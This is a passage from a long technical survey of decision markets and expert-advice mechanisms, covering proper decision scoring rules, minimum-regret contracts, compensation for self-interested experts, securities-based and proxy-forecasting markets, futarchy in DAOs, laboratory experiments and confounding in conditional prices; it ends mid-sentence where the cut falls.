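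Chen and colleagues had also proved that a strictly proper recommendation rule exists if a strictly convex function represents the principal's preferences. Such a rule gives the expert a strict incentive to report the whole distribution of outcomes for the recommended action. They left open which preferences can be represented this way.

With only two outcomes, a principal who wants the highest chance of success satisfies this condition, because p² is strictly convex and ranks actions in the same order as p. This is why the 2010 rule elicits the whole forecast for the chosen action. With three or more outcomes that differ in utility, many distributions have the same expected utility, and a principal who maximises expected utility is indifferent between them.

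The condition requires G to match only the principal's strict preferences, but G still can't break ties in favour of the more predictable action. The first half of Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof shows that any such tie-break, however small, would outweigh a sufficiently small difference in expected utility and reverse one of the principal's strict preferences. G must therefore have the same value for all distributions with the same expected utility, so it can't be strictly convex.

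The two results apply to different principals. Suppose the company valued predictability, and ranked actions by expected profit plus $100,000 times the sum of the squared probabilities. The earlier payment of 1 per cent of the profit plus $1,000 times the quadratic score would then suit it, because an honest expert's expected payment would be exactly 1 per cent of the value the company places on the chosen action. This company would want to choose wind in the last row of the table, and the payment would give the expert a strict incentive to report the whole distribution honestly. The same payment leads to bad advice only for a company that cares solely about expected profit.

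The impossibility result still applies if the principal dislikes risk. For such a principal, the utility of $10 million may be less than twice the utility of $5 million. It still maximises expected utility, but it must pay the expert in proportion to that utility rather than to profit.

### Several experts and the ban on short selling

Chen and colleagues left open how to pay several experts for recommendations and divide the credit among them. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider experts who each have a private piece of evidence and agree on how to interpret all the pieces together. In one of their designs, each expert reveals their own evidence and recommends an action for every combination of evidence the others might reveal. The principal takes the action recommended most often for the evidence actually revealed and pays every expert by a proper decision scoring rule. No expert can gain by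 lying if the others are honest.

They also prove a converse. If the other experts' evidence rules out none of the beliefs that one expert might hold about the actions, any payment scheme that leads the principal to the best action must pay that expert by a proper decision scoring rule. The results for a single expert therefore apply to each member of the group.

Another of their examples shows why the condition matters. One expert sometimes knows for certain which action is best, while a second knows the probabilities of the outcomes. When the first expert makes a recommendation, the principal always follows it, so the second can't change the decision and the principal can safely use the quadratic rule to pay for the whole forecast. Real groups probably fall between the two cases, since experts can usually rule out some absurd claims but not every claim that would change the decision.

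Therefore, no expert may sell shares short, which means selling shares they don't own in order to profit if the price falls. Suppose the other experts' evidence points to solar and implies a share value of 5, but one expert knows that a share would be worth only 3 if the company built solar and 4 if it built wind. If this expert could sell a share short at 5, they would expect to gain 2 under solar and 1 under wind, so they would do better to say nothing about wind. If they owned a share instead, they would gain by recommending wind, because that would raise its value from 3 to 4.

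In an ordinary prediction market, short selling lets pessimists correct a price that is too high. The ban on short selling prevents experts from holding fewer than zero shares, but pessimists can still report a low estimate because the principal can give experts shares at the start and offer to buy some back.

The ban is connected to a less welcome result, that the principal can't pay experts according to how much they change its mind. Suppose everyone expects solar to earn $5 million and wind $3 million. An expert's research might confirm both figures, or it might show that solar will earn only $1 million and wind $5 million. If the other experts have nothing to add, the best action will earn $5 million in either case. A proper rule must therefore pay the same expected amount for both findings, although the second improves the company's decision by $4 million and the first changes nothing.

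Under a strictly proper decision scoring rule, even an expert whose evidence turns out to be useless expects to earn something, whereas a market scoring rule would pay nothing to a trader who merely agreed with the market. The only way Oesterheld and Conitzer see to favour useful experts is to set each expert's number of shares in advance, according to how much the principal would pay for that expert's evidence before seeing it.

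### How large a share the principal should give

Paying an expert a trillionth of the profit is enough to make honest advice optimal if the expert already has the information, but it won't persuade anyone to do expensive research. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) therefore adds the cost of research to the model. The principal doesn't know what the experts could find out or what it would cost them, and can't observe their effort. The paper measures utility relative to the best that the principal could expect without advice.

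The principal compares its result with an ideal in which it could direct the research itself and reimburse only the cost. The shortfall is its regret, and the aim is to make the largest possible regret as small as possible. With one expert, the answer is to give away half the profit. Suppose the best available research would raise the expected profit by $1 million and the principal offers a share s. Two situations limit its choice:

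- If the research is free, the expert does it, but the principal pays away s × $1 million that it could have kept.
- If the research costs slightly more than s × $1 million, the expert doesn't do it. The principal gets nothing, when it could have gained almost (1 − s) × $1 million.

A larger share increases the regret in the first situation and reduces it in the second. The two regrets are equal when s is one half, and the principal then does at most $500,000 worse than the ideal.

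With n experts, the best contract gives each expert 1/(n + 1) of the profit. The largest regret is n/(n + 1) of the value of the best research before costs, so it rises from a half with one expert to nine-tenths with nine. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment scheme achieves this bound, even one that also uses the experts' forecasts. To achieve it in every situation, the principal must pay the same expected amount for all distributions with the same expected profit, so the payment must again be a fixed share.

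Giving away half or more of the profit is expensive, and the bound reflects how little the principal knows, including whether every expert has something useful to find out. If all the experts can do the same research at the same cost, and each piece of research is either essential or redundant, the principal can lower its largest regret by giving them unequal shares. With two identical experts, giving one 40 per cent and the other 20 per cent lowers the largest regret from 67 to 60 per cent of the research's value. If both pieces of research are free, the principal gives away 60 per cent. If it needs one piece costing just over 40 per cent, or two costing just over 20 per cent each, it gets nothing and misses a net gain of almost 60 per cent.

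A principal who knows that research costs little relative to its value can offer the expert a much smaller share. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend a result by Chassang and Carroll. With one expert, that result guarantees the principal at least (1 − s)(v − c/s), where s is the expert's share, v is the value of the research and c is its cost. If the research costs 1 per cent of its value, a 10 per cent share guarantees the principal at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of that value.

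With several experts, the regret bounds apply only to the equilibrium that is best for the principal. If each expert's research is useless without the others', no expert gains by researching alone, so the principal may get nothing. The fixed share also makes experts pay part of any loss, which they may be unable or unwilling to do. This isn't a problem if the principal can always abandon the project at no cost.

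Selling shares at rising prices also has a drawback when research is costly. Suppose the company uses the 2010 rule, and solar has a 0.5 chance of success and wind 0.25. The expert can afford only one of two studies. The first will show that solar's true chance is either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. The company will choose solar in either case, so the study is useless to it. The second has a 20 per cent chance of showing that wind's true chance is 0.55, and the company will then switch to wind. Otherwise, it will show that wind's chance is 0.175, and the company will stay with solar.

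| Study | Increase in the company's chance of success | Increase in the expert's expected payment under the 2010 rule | Increase with one fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Wind | 0.01 | 0.0105 | 0.01 |

Under the 2010 rule, the expert prefers the useless study because knowing solar's chance more precisely helps them decide how many shares to buy, whereas an expert paid a fixed share prefers the useful study. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that fixed shares are the only payments that get the expert to recommend the best action without ever making irrelevant research more attractive than relevant research. A company that also wants to know the expected profit may therefore have to accept worse incentives for research.

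### What the principal gives up

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that choosing at random, unlike their approach, can elicit the full distribution for every action and fits easily into a market. A company that pays for a recommendation learns at most the expected utility of the action it takes. If it chooses solar and the government then refuses planning permission, it has no reliable forecast for wind and would have to remove solar from the list and ask again. It also cannot check whether the expert was wrong about wind.

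An expert with shares is also no longer neutral, because they want the project to succeed. Researchers disagree about whether trained AI predictors should have such a stake, and Hudson proposes a zero-sum competition between predictors instead.

The expert's stake also gives them the right incentive only if it is based on what the principal values. If the company pays a share of the first year's profit but cares about profit over the next twenty years, the expert will recommend the plant that earns the most in its first year. A small share does not protect the company from an expert with outside interests either. In the opening example, an expert with a 1 per cent share expects $25,000 more from recommending solar, but would recommend wind if they would also receive a $40,000 consulting contract for the wind farm.

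## 2012–2026: compensation payments, tradable securities and proxy outcomes

An expert who owns a small share of the energy company's profit might still recommend the wrong plant to get a $40,000 consulting contract on the wind farm. If the company knew about the contract, it could deduct $40,000 from the expert's payment whenever it chose wind. The expert would then gain nothing from the contract and would again recommend solar.

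Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, developed this idea into a general payment rule. Wenlong Wang and Thomas Pfeiffer later proposed letting traders in randomised decision markets buy tickets instead of reporting probabilities. They also proposed scoring forecasts of something the company can observe whichever action it takes. All three lines of work rest on proofs and computer simulations, and none has yet included a trial with people.

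### Deducting the expert's own benefit

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, uses the example of a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if she rents it. Boutilier assumes that the mayor knows the size of this benefit and that her choice doesn't affect whether it rains, so she can check the forecast wherever she holds the ceremony.

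His compensation rule pays

C(p, w) = S(p, w) − b(a, w)

where S is an ordinary proper scoring rule, a is the action that the report p leads to, and b(a, w) is what that action is worth to the expert when the outcome is w. The expert receives C from the principal and b from the action itself, and the two add up to S. Honesty is therefore optimal for the same reason as in ordinary forecasting. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form, and that the rule is strictly proper exactly when S is.

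Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.5, and pays the forecaster $100 times the quadratic score. The forecaster believes the chance is 0.4 and would gain $30 if the mayor rented the hall.

| Reported chance of rain | Mayor's choice | Expected score payment | Benefit from the choice | Total without deduction | Total with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
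| 0.4 | Park | $52 | $0 | $52 | $52 |
| 0.5 | Hall | $50 | $30 | $80 | $50 |

The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold. The mayor can announce the scoring rule and promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the chosen venue.

The deduction can make experts unwilling to take part. If the mayor paid only $40 times the score, a forecaster who honestly reported 0.6 would expect a score payment of $20.80 and a deduction of $30, and so would lose $9.20 on average. A forecaster who thought the mayor would rent the hall anyway would also do better to give no forecast and collect the $30. A flat fee of $10 solves both problems here.

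The cheapest proper rule under which the expert is always willing to take part pays the difference in value to the expert between their favourite action and the one the principal takes. In the example, the mayor would pay the forecaster $30 after choosing the park and nothing after choosing the hall. The forecaster would end up with $30 whatever they reported, so they would have no financial reason either to lie or to be accurate.

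This can be expensive when the expert has a lot at stake. Boutilier advises principals to consult experts whose interests match their own or are comparatively small, or employees they can require to forecast.

### When the principal only partly knows the expert's interests

A principal rarely knows an expert's interests exactly. Boutilier assumes that the principal knows the expert's value for each action and outcome to within a range of width δ. If the principal deducts any figure within each range, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. If the principal uses the same point in every range, such as the middle, the limit falls to δ.

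Suppose the mayor knows only that the hall is worth between $29 and $31 to the forecaster and the park between −$1 and $1. She deducts $30 for the hall and nothing for the park, so the forecaster can gain at most $2 from a lie that changes her choice. If she pays $100 times the quadratic score, misreporting by e costs the forecaster $200 × e², so the forecaster will never misreport by more than 0.1.

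The harm to the mayor is also limited, because small lies change her choice only when the two venues are almost equally good. If the hall costs $500 more than the park and rain in the park would do $1,000 of damage, the worst lie makes her rent the hall when the chance of rain is 0.4. She spends an extra $500 to avoid an expected loss of $400, so she is $100 worse off on average.

Quadrupling the score payments would halve both the largest lie and the largest loss. Boutilier points out that the penalty needs to be steep only near the threshold, since a lie elsewhere doesn't change the decision.

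Compensation is harder to arrange in a market. The deduction depends on the choice that a trader's report would have led to, but a later trader may overturn that choice. The earlier trader would then have the amount deducted without receiving the benefit, and so may do better by misreporting to maximise the compensation alone. Boutilier also finds that the principal generally has to subsidise each trader separately, so the cost grows with the number of traders, which it does not under an ordinary market scoring rule.

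The assumption that the action doesn't affect the event is more restrictive. The 2012 conference version of Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* replaces the mayor with a strategy officer who asks the head of a division to forecast demand for a new product before deciding whether to develop it. This conflict of interest is more realistic, but a company that abandons a product usually never learns how well it would have sold. The deduction removes the expert's outside reason to steer the decision, but a principal that can observe only the outcome of the action it takes still needs another method, such as random decisions or payment in shares.

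### Tickets for a randomised decision market

Wang and Pfeiffer started from the randomised decision market. Because it divides each payment by the probability of the action taken, a trader may owe a large sum after the draw, and the company must track what each trader could owe. Traders are also more used to buying tickets than to reporting probabilities.

In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, traders buy tickets from an automated market maker and pay for them immediately. Each ticket names an action and an outcome. It pays $1/φ if the company takes that action and the outcome follows, where φ is the probability that the company would choose that action. Otherwise it pays nothing. Unlike in Hanson's original design, the company gives no refund for tickets on actions it doesn't take.

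Suppose the company draws wind with probability φ. A ticket on wind succeeding pays $1/φ if the company draws wind and wind then succeeds, and nothing otherwise. The two φs cancel, so the ticket is worth $1 times the probability that wind succeeds if drawn, as in an ordinary prediction market. The trader therefore expects the same profit from trading tickets as from making the equivalent change to the forecast under a scoring rule.

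The actual payments differ. Suppose a ticket on wind's success costs 20 cents, and the price rises by one cent with each ticket sold. A trader who believes wind has a 0.75 chance of success buys 55 tickets for $26.13, which raises the price to 75 cents. The company has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wind, so each winning ticket pays $10. The trader could also raise the forecast to 0.75 by selling the company 55 tickets on wind's failure for $28.88.

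| Result | Probability | Scoring-rule market | Buying tickets on success | Selling tickets on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes solar | 90% | $0 | −$26.13 | $28.88 |
| Wind succeeds | 7.5% | $288.75 | $523.88 | $28.88 |
| Wind fails | 2.5% | −$261.25 | −$26.13 | −$521.13 |
| Average | | $15.13 | $15.13 | $15.13 |

Buying tickets is equivalent to taking part in the scoring-rule market and also entering a fair lottery, with a stake of $26.13 and a 10 per cent chance of paying ten times that amount. The lottery does not change the buyer's average profit, but it limits the possible loss to the purchase price, however unlikely the company is to choose wind.

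The company takes on the risk instead. A trader can buy equal numbers of tickets on wind's success and failure, which leaves both prices unchanged. A thousand such pairs cost $1,000, and the company must pay $10,000 for them if it draws wind. The company can't know in advance how many pairs people will buy, so the amount it might owe has no limit, even if it never lets an action's probability fall below 10 per cent.

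These pairs don't reward manipulation. In the combined market that Othman and Sandholm considered, a trader could buy cheap tickets on an unlikely choice and then make the company choose it. Here, raising the probability that the company chooses wind reduces the payout on each winning ticket in the same proportion. As in the scoring-rule version, this protection depends on the company following the draw.

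### Insuring the draw

In *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, Wang (2020) proposes passing the lottery on to an insurer. The insurer charges a premium I for an action and pays I/φ if the company draws that action. This is a fair bet if the insurer doesn't mind risk.

In the example, the company could pay the insurer the $26.13 it received for the tickets. If the company drew wind, the insurer would pay it $261.25. The company would then owe $288.75 after a success, the same as in the scoring-rule market, and the number of pairs of tickets people had bought would no longer matter.

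*Securities Based Decision Markets* adds a fuller version of the insurance. The company pays a premium of $55, one dollar for each ticket on success, and receives $550 if it draws wind, which covers everything it could owe the trader. Whatever the probability of wind, the company can lose at most $28.88, the premium minus the $26.13 from the ticket sale. It could therefore choose its least preferred action with a much smaller probability without risking a huge loss.

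The insurer would bear that risk. If wind had a 0.1 per cent chance and was drawn, the insurer would owe $55,000 in return for the same $55 premium. Wang and Pfeiffer accept that a real insurer would want an additional fee. The insurer would also need to trust or control the draw, because the company receives money when it draws an unlikely action. The insurance covers only the payments, so the company must still build the worse plant if the draw selects it.

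No experiment has compared the ticket version of a decision market with the scoring-rule version. Wang and Pfeiffer cite laboratory experiments by Jian and Sami, who found that the two formats perform similarly in ordinary prediction markets. But traders in those experiments didn't have to value a ticket that would pay nothing nine times out of ten because of a random draw.

### Simulated traders learn to report honestly

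Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the randomised scoring-rule market with the same two urns and the same kind of traders they had used for the max decision rule. The market now chose the urn with the higher final forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other urn 10 per cent. It paid each trader the improvement in the logarithmic score divided by the chosen urn's probability of being selected.

The simulations used 3, 5, 9 or 15 balls, with each ball shown to a different trader in one version and all of them shown to a single trader in the other. Both versions learned to produce final forecasts close to the correct Bayesian forecast given all the balls, and they chose good urns about equally often. They did slightly worse than an ideal decision maker because the market was designed to choose the less promising urn a tenth of the time.

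Wang and Pfeiffer measured how many rounds each version took to bring its mean squared error below 0.005. The single trader needed more rounds as the number of balls increased, but the groups did not. Each member of a group had to learn only how to combine one ball with the previous forecast.

These results support the theory for traders who learn from repeated scores, but the case for random decisions is less clear. With three traders, random decisions led to final forecasts about as accurate as those under the max decision rule. The main difference was that the three traders earned similar amounts, whereas under the max rule the first took most of the reward. The simulations kept the lower probability at 10 per cent, so they don't show how well traders would learn if the company took an action once in a thousand rounds and multiplied the payment accordingly.

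### Forecasting a proxy

Some principals can't reasonably choose at random. Wang (2023), in *Decision Markets Implementations*, gives the example of a doctor who asks specialists about two treatments and would have to give some patients the one with the less favourable forecasts. Scoring the specialists on something other than the result of the treatment would remove the need to choose at random.

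*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* describes such a scheme. The principal has a private piece of evidence about one of the actions, which serves as the proxy, and asks traders to forecast it. The principal scores the forecasts against the evidence, then combines the two and takes the best action with certainty. Since the decision can't change evidence that the principal already has, traders can't improve their scores by steering the decision.

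Suppose each plant is equally likely to be good or bad. A test is favourable with probability 2/3 for a good plant and 1/3 for a bad one. The company has secretly tested solar. One trader has a favourable result from a separate test of solar, and another has one from a test of wind.

The first trader now believes that solar has a 2/3 chance of being good. The chance that the company's own test was favourable is therefore

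2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

and the trader raises the forecast for that test from 0.5 to 0.556. The second trader does the same for wind. The company works backwards from these forecasts and gives each plant a 2/3 chance of being good. But its own test of solar was unfavourable, which reduces solar's chance to 1/2. It builds wind.

Under the quadratic rule, the first trader loses 0.12 because the company's test contradicted the forecast, and would have lost the same if the company had built solar. The second trader receives nothing because the company has no test of wind. Traders must therefore not know which plant the company has tested, or they would have no reason to forecast the other plant honestly. The scheme moves the uncertainty from the decision to which forecast the company can score.

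Traders must also forecast the result of the company's test, not whether the action is good. In the paper's worked example, traders report 0.67, the chance that the action is good. A trader who reported 0.67 for the test would expect to lose 0.019, whereas the correct report of 0.556 has an expected gain of 0.006.

### What a weak proxy does

The incentive depends on how strongly the proxy is linked to the real outcome. The following table shows the expected gain under the quadratic rule for a trader who believes solar has a 2/3 chance of being good and starts from a forecast of 0.5. The last column shows how far a small mistake in the forecast would mislead the company.

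| What the company scores | Chance of a favourable result if solar is good / bad | Honest forecast | Expected gain | Error in solar's inferred chance if the forecast is 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether solar is good | 1 / 0 | 0.667 | 0.056 | 0.01 |
| The company's test | 0.667 / 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| A weak proxy | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.503 | 0.00002 | 0.50 |

With the weak proxy, honesty is still strictly best, but the reward is 2,500 times smaller than for forecasting the outcome itself, so hardly anyone would do research to earn it. A trader who rounded 0.503 to 0.51 would convince the company that solar was certain to be good. If the proxy had no link to the outcome at all, the honest forecast would be 0.5 whatever the trader knew, and the company would learn nothing from it.

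The proxy must also share no errors with the traders' information. A trader who found out the result of the company's test could raise the forecast from 0.5 to 1 and gain 0.5, about 80 times the expected reward for an honest, independent test of solar, but the company would learn nothing new. If the company and the traders all relied on the same consultant, the traders would be rewarded for predicting the consultant's opinion, even if it was wrong.

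In Wang and Pfeiffer's scheme, a principal without its own evidence can give one expert a share of the profit in exchange for evidence, then use that evidence to score the others. Alternatively, it can collect evidence from two experts by peer prediction, which rewards people when their reports agree and uses their past reports to penalise automatic agreement. Both methods fail if the people who supply the proxy evidence collude with those who forecast it.

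Wang and Pfeiffer simulated only the version in which the principal has its own evidence, with three traders and the 2/3 and 1/3 probabilities used above. After about 5 million rounds, the principal chose good urns as often as a Bayesian calculation that used everyone's evidence. A company makes too few investments to learn the link between proxy and outcome this way, so it would have to know the link beforehand. The simulation didn't vary the strength of that link, and Wang and Pfeiffer left experiments with people to future work.

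### Separating the decision from the adviser's score

Proxy forecasting works because a report can't change the outcome used to score it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) makes this an explicit requirement called settlement factorization. The principal may use all the advice to make its decision, but once the decision is fixed, an adviser's report must not influence the result used to score that adviser. The purpose is to pay advisers for information, effort or value to the decision rather than for control over the evaluation.

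Della Penna mainly considers written advice that a language model reads and judges. If the same model picks a contractor because of a persuasive proposal and later decides whether the work succeeded, the proposal may also influence that decision. Possible safeguards include hidden tests, later audits, and judgments based only on other people's reports.

The requirement needn't hold perfectly. Let ε be the most by which an adviser's report can change the probability of any evaluation result once the decision is fixed. Let L be the largest difference that the evaluation can make to the payment, and γ the amount by which honesty would beat lying if ε were zero. Della Penna proves that the influence reduces this advantage by at most 2Lε, and that some cases reach this limit. If the adviser could also gain up to D from the decision itself, honesty remains best whenever

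γ > D + 2Lε

For example, suppose the evaluation can change the payment by $1,000, honesty has an advantage of $100, and the adviser has a $40 interest in the decision. The adviser still does best by reporting honestly if the report can change the probability of any evaluation result by less than 3 percentage points. Multiplying all the payments by ten raises this limit to 4.8 points, but no increase can raise it to 5. Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, as in Boutilier's model, but they also make it more profitable to influence the evaluator.

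The condition leaves the source of the advantage γ unspecified. An adviser paid by the quadratic score for the chosen plant could fully satisfy the independence requirement and still steer the company to the more predictable plant. Della Penna therefore treats compensation rules, proxies and random decisions as ways of making honesty profitable, and factorization as a way of preserving that incentive in practice. For numerical forecasts, γ is smaller for smaller lies, so any influence on the evaluation can make small enough lies profitable.

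A principal would have to estimate ε before relying on the formula. Della Penna argues that testing an evaluator from the outside can't establish that ε is small when there are many possible evaluation results. The alternative is to limit the influence by design, for example with differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to a calculation that no single report can change its result by much.

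## Decision markets in use to 2026, and why a conditional price may not measure an effect

Teschner and colleagues say that organisations running markets on the consequences of their choices commonly consult the prices but make the decision themselves. Some blockchain organisations let the prices determine the decision. Laboratory experiments give some idea of how much misreporting to expect in each case. But even if every trader is honest, the price of an outcome given an action can be a poor guide to the action's effect, because it also reflects the reasons someone would take that action.

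### Prices that advise and prices that decide

During the 1996 American presidential campaign, the Iowa Electronic Markets ran conditional markets on how Bill Clinton would do against each of several possible Republican nominees. Republicans could have used the prices to look for their strongest candidate, but they chose their nominee through primaries, and no rule made the result depend on the prices.

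Blockchains made it easier to bind an organisation to act on decision market prices. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, runs largely on computer code and has no central management. Buterin (2014), in *An Introduction to Futarchy*, argued that DAOs would let people try out new forms of governance quickly. Most DAOs decide by a vote among holders of their tradable tokens, which often gives a few people most of the power. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) cites a sample of 21 DAOs. In 17 of them, fewer than ten token holders or delegates controlled a majority of the votes. Small holders have little reason to study a proposal before voting, whereas a trader who understands it can make money in a decision market.

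A DAO can use a form of futarchy in which traders price its token in two conditional markets, one for a proposal passing and one for it failing. If the token costs $1.05 in the first market and $1.00 in the second, the proposal passes. MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has decided proposals this way since 2023. In 2025 Optimism, which runs a network built on Ethereum, tried using play-money conditional markets to choose which projects to fund. Neither made its decisions at random, so by the full-support theorem neither could strictly reward honesty about every proposal.

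*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a self-interested proposer to push the "pass" price above the "fail" price without adding matching value for token holders. It concludes that these markets can't yet be both open to everyone and fully automatic, because some of the defences need human reviewers. In a simulation of ordinary election betting, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that a rich trader with a mistaken view could also move the price, in proportion to their share of the market's capital, until other traders corrected it. A temporary distortion is more harmful in a decision market than in an election forecast, because it can change the decision if it is present when the organisation reads the price.

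### What people do in laboratory markets

Teschner and colleagues tested whether people manipulate decision markets when they have no stake in the decision. They recruited American workers online and rejected nearly half for failing a test of the rules. Each market concerned two urns of 100 balls, one with 68 black balls and the other with 32. A computer played the principal, whose goal was to draw a black ball. The traders knew the contents of both urns, and the trading screen showed them what they could expect to earn from each. In half the rounds, a trader could earn more by getting the principal to draw from the worse urn.

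In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone with an automated market maker, under one of four rules:

| How the principal chose | Worse urn ended with the higher price | Principal chose the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 17.4% | No choice to make |
| Tossed a fair coin | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Favoured the higher price, with some randomness | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always followed the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

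People manipulated prices, but not often. When the principal drew from both urns, the errors in the two prices added up to roughly 35 points. Under the two rules that used the prices, the total was about 6 points higher in the rounds where lying could pay. Ordinary mistakes therefore caused far more of the error than strategic lying did, even though lying earned about five times as much as honesty on average.

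Teschner and colleagues conclude that random decisions do more harm than good. But their evidence counts against only the rule they tested, which chose the higher-priced urn just two-thirds of the time or so. With the same prices, a rule that chose the higher-priced urn 99 per cent of the time would have chosen the worse urn in about 22 per cent of cases. The article also doesn't describe dividing payments by the probability of the choice, and without that division there is no theoretical reason to expect traders to be honest.

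The second experiment put 186 people in pairs and compared the fair coin with the rule of always following the higher price, which rewarded lying. The traders had a clock, so they could try to lie at the last moment. Price errors were no larger under the higher-price rule, and Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation, but the data are too noisy to show that. The estimated difference was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the first experiment.

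*An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023) tested the payments that theory recommends. In 2020, 96 people at the University of Auckland traded in markets on whether each of two urns was mostly red (eight red balls and two blue) or mostly blue (the reverse). They traded in groups of four, and each trader saw one ball from one urn. After trading, the experimenter revealed both urns in one version, only the urn with the higher price for red (the favourite) in another, and one urn drawn at random in a third, with a 75 per cent chance of drawing the favourite. In the random version, winning tickets paid $1 divided by the chance of revealing that urn, or $1.33 for the favourite and $4 for the other. Wang and Pfeiffer's tickets use the same payment, so the thesis provides some of the evidence from people that their papers lack.

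| What the experimenter revealed | Average error in the price | Average price of red when both traders had seen a blue ball |
|---|---|---|
| Both urns | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| The urn with the higher price for red | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| One urn, drawn 75/25 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The correct price in the last column is 0.06, and the observed price was furthest from it when the higher price determined which urn the experimenter revealed. ElKashef suggests that people avoided betting on blue because doing so lowered the price of red and made the bet less likely to pay. The design strengthened this effect because tickets on the other urn became worthless in that market, whereas Hanson's design would have refunded them. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much a decision market with refunds would distort prices.

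The random version's average error fell between those of the other two and didn't differ significantly from either. The analysis probably overstates its precision, because it treats 384 urns as separate observations although only 32 people traded under each rule, each in eight rounds. ElKashef also summarises an earlier experiment by Eskil Forsell, in which decision markets forecast less accurately than a prediction market whether or not their payments rewarded honesty. ElKashef attributes this to the experiment's complexity, since traders had to price five ranges of a numerical outcome.

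These traders gained nothing from the decision itself. *Collective Intelligence in Market-Based Social Decision Making* (Gimpel and Teschner, 2013) reports that people who do have a stake in it manipulate the market and worsen the decision. Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm. In the experiments of *Manipulation and mistrust in prediction markets* (2022), managers who suspected it made too little use of the prices and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market. Conditional markets may still beat the alternatives. *Conditional Prediction Markets as Corporate Decision Support Systems* (Sprenger, Bolster and Venkateswaran) found that markets gave more accurate and less volatile forecasts than group discussions.

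### When accurate prices give bad advice

Suppose a firm will be worth 120 in good times and 80 in bad times, which are equally likely. Firing its chief executive would add 5 in either case. The firm would be worth 105 on average if the board always fired the chief executive and 100 if it never did.

The board knows whether times are good or bad, but traders don't. It fires the head with probability 0.1 in good times and 0.9 in bad times. A firing therefore means that times are probably bad, and traders who understand this will value the firm at

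- 0.1 × 125 + 0.9 × 85 = 89 if the board fires the head, and
- 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 80 = 116 if it doesn't.

Both prices are right, in the sense that a trader who paid more than 89 in the "fired" market would lose money on average. But anyone who took the gap of 27 as the effect of a firing would keep the head and forgo a benefit of 5. Firings happen mostly in bad times, which lowers the "fired" price by 32 relative to the other price, and the true benefit of 5 offsets only part of that.

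A much weaker link between the state of the firm and the board's choice is enough to reverse the ranking:

| Chance of firing in good times / bad times | Price if fired | Price if kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 105 | 100 |
| 45% / 55% | 103 | 102 |
| 40% / 60% | 101 | 104 |
| 10% / 90% | 89 | 116 |

Statisticians call this confounding. It is separate from misreporting because nobody in the example lies or tries to influence the board. A scoring rule can't fix it by making traders more honest, since 89 and 116 are already honest answers to the question traders are asked.

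*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post by Anders_H, illustrates the problem with an imaginary election. The chance of a nuclear attack is two in seven whichever candidate an outside power installs, but when a candidate wins in the ordinary way, the chance depends on who won. Market prices conditional on the winner would therefore differ, even though the choice of president doesn't cause the difference.

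### The exchange between Dynomight and Hanson

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight had raised the objection in 2022, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and put it more forcefully in June 2025, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. The later post imagines two markets on Tesla's share price, one if the board fires Elon Musk and one if it doesn't. Traders might think that a new chief executive would do slightly better. They might also think that the chair would fire Musk only if she had resolved to ruin him, and that she would then go on to damage the company. The price if Musk is fired would then be lower than the price if he stays, even though firing him would help the company.

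Letting the prices decide would remove the influence of the chair's motives, but Dynomight argues that the prices themselves can carry information that a trader doesn't yet have. Suppose you think a bent coin has a 40 per cent chance of landing heads, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $1 for heads. Before the toss, a laser scan will measure the coin, and you will get your money back if its true chance of heads is below 50 per cent. The ticket is worth at least 50 cents, because the bet stands only if the chance of heads is at least 50 per cent. A market works like a less reliable scan if later traders learn more about the coin. The first of Wang and Pfeiffer's simulated traders overstated the quality of both urns for the same reason.

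Conditional prices can rank the actions in the wrong order. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time, while coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. A market will toss the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. If traders will learn the truth about B before the market closes, a ticket that pays $1 if B lands heads is worth almost $1 now. If B always lands heads, the ticket will pay, and if B always lands tails, the market will toss A and refund the buyer. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how Bolton Bailey tried this on the forecasting site Manifold, where traders bid B far above A.

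The early price was misleading, but the market's final choice was good because traders knew by the close which kind of coin B was. Tossing B if it always landed heads, and A otherwise, gives a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 0.836 chance of heads, compared with 0.60 from choosing A at the start. A reader commented under Dynomight's essay that the inflated price lasts only while buyers expect someone to correct it. A buyer whose purchase would itself cause B to be tossed, with no more news to come, should pay only 59 cents for B.

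Dynomight therefore described a case in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that everyone learns the truth about B. Half the time, the market closes first. B is then the favourite, so the market tosses it and it lands heads with probability 0.59. The other half of the time, the market tosses B only if it always lands heads. The value of a ticket on B before the news is thus

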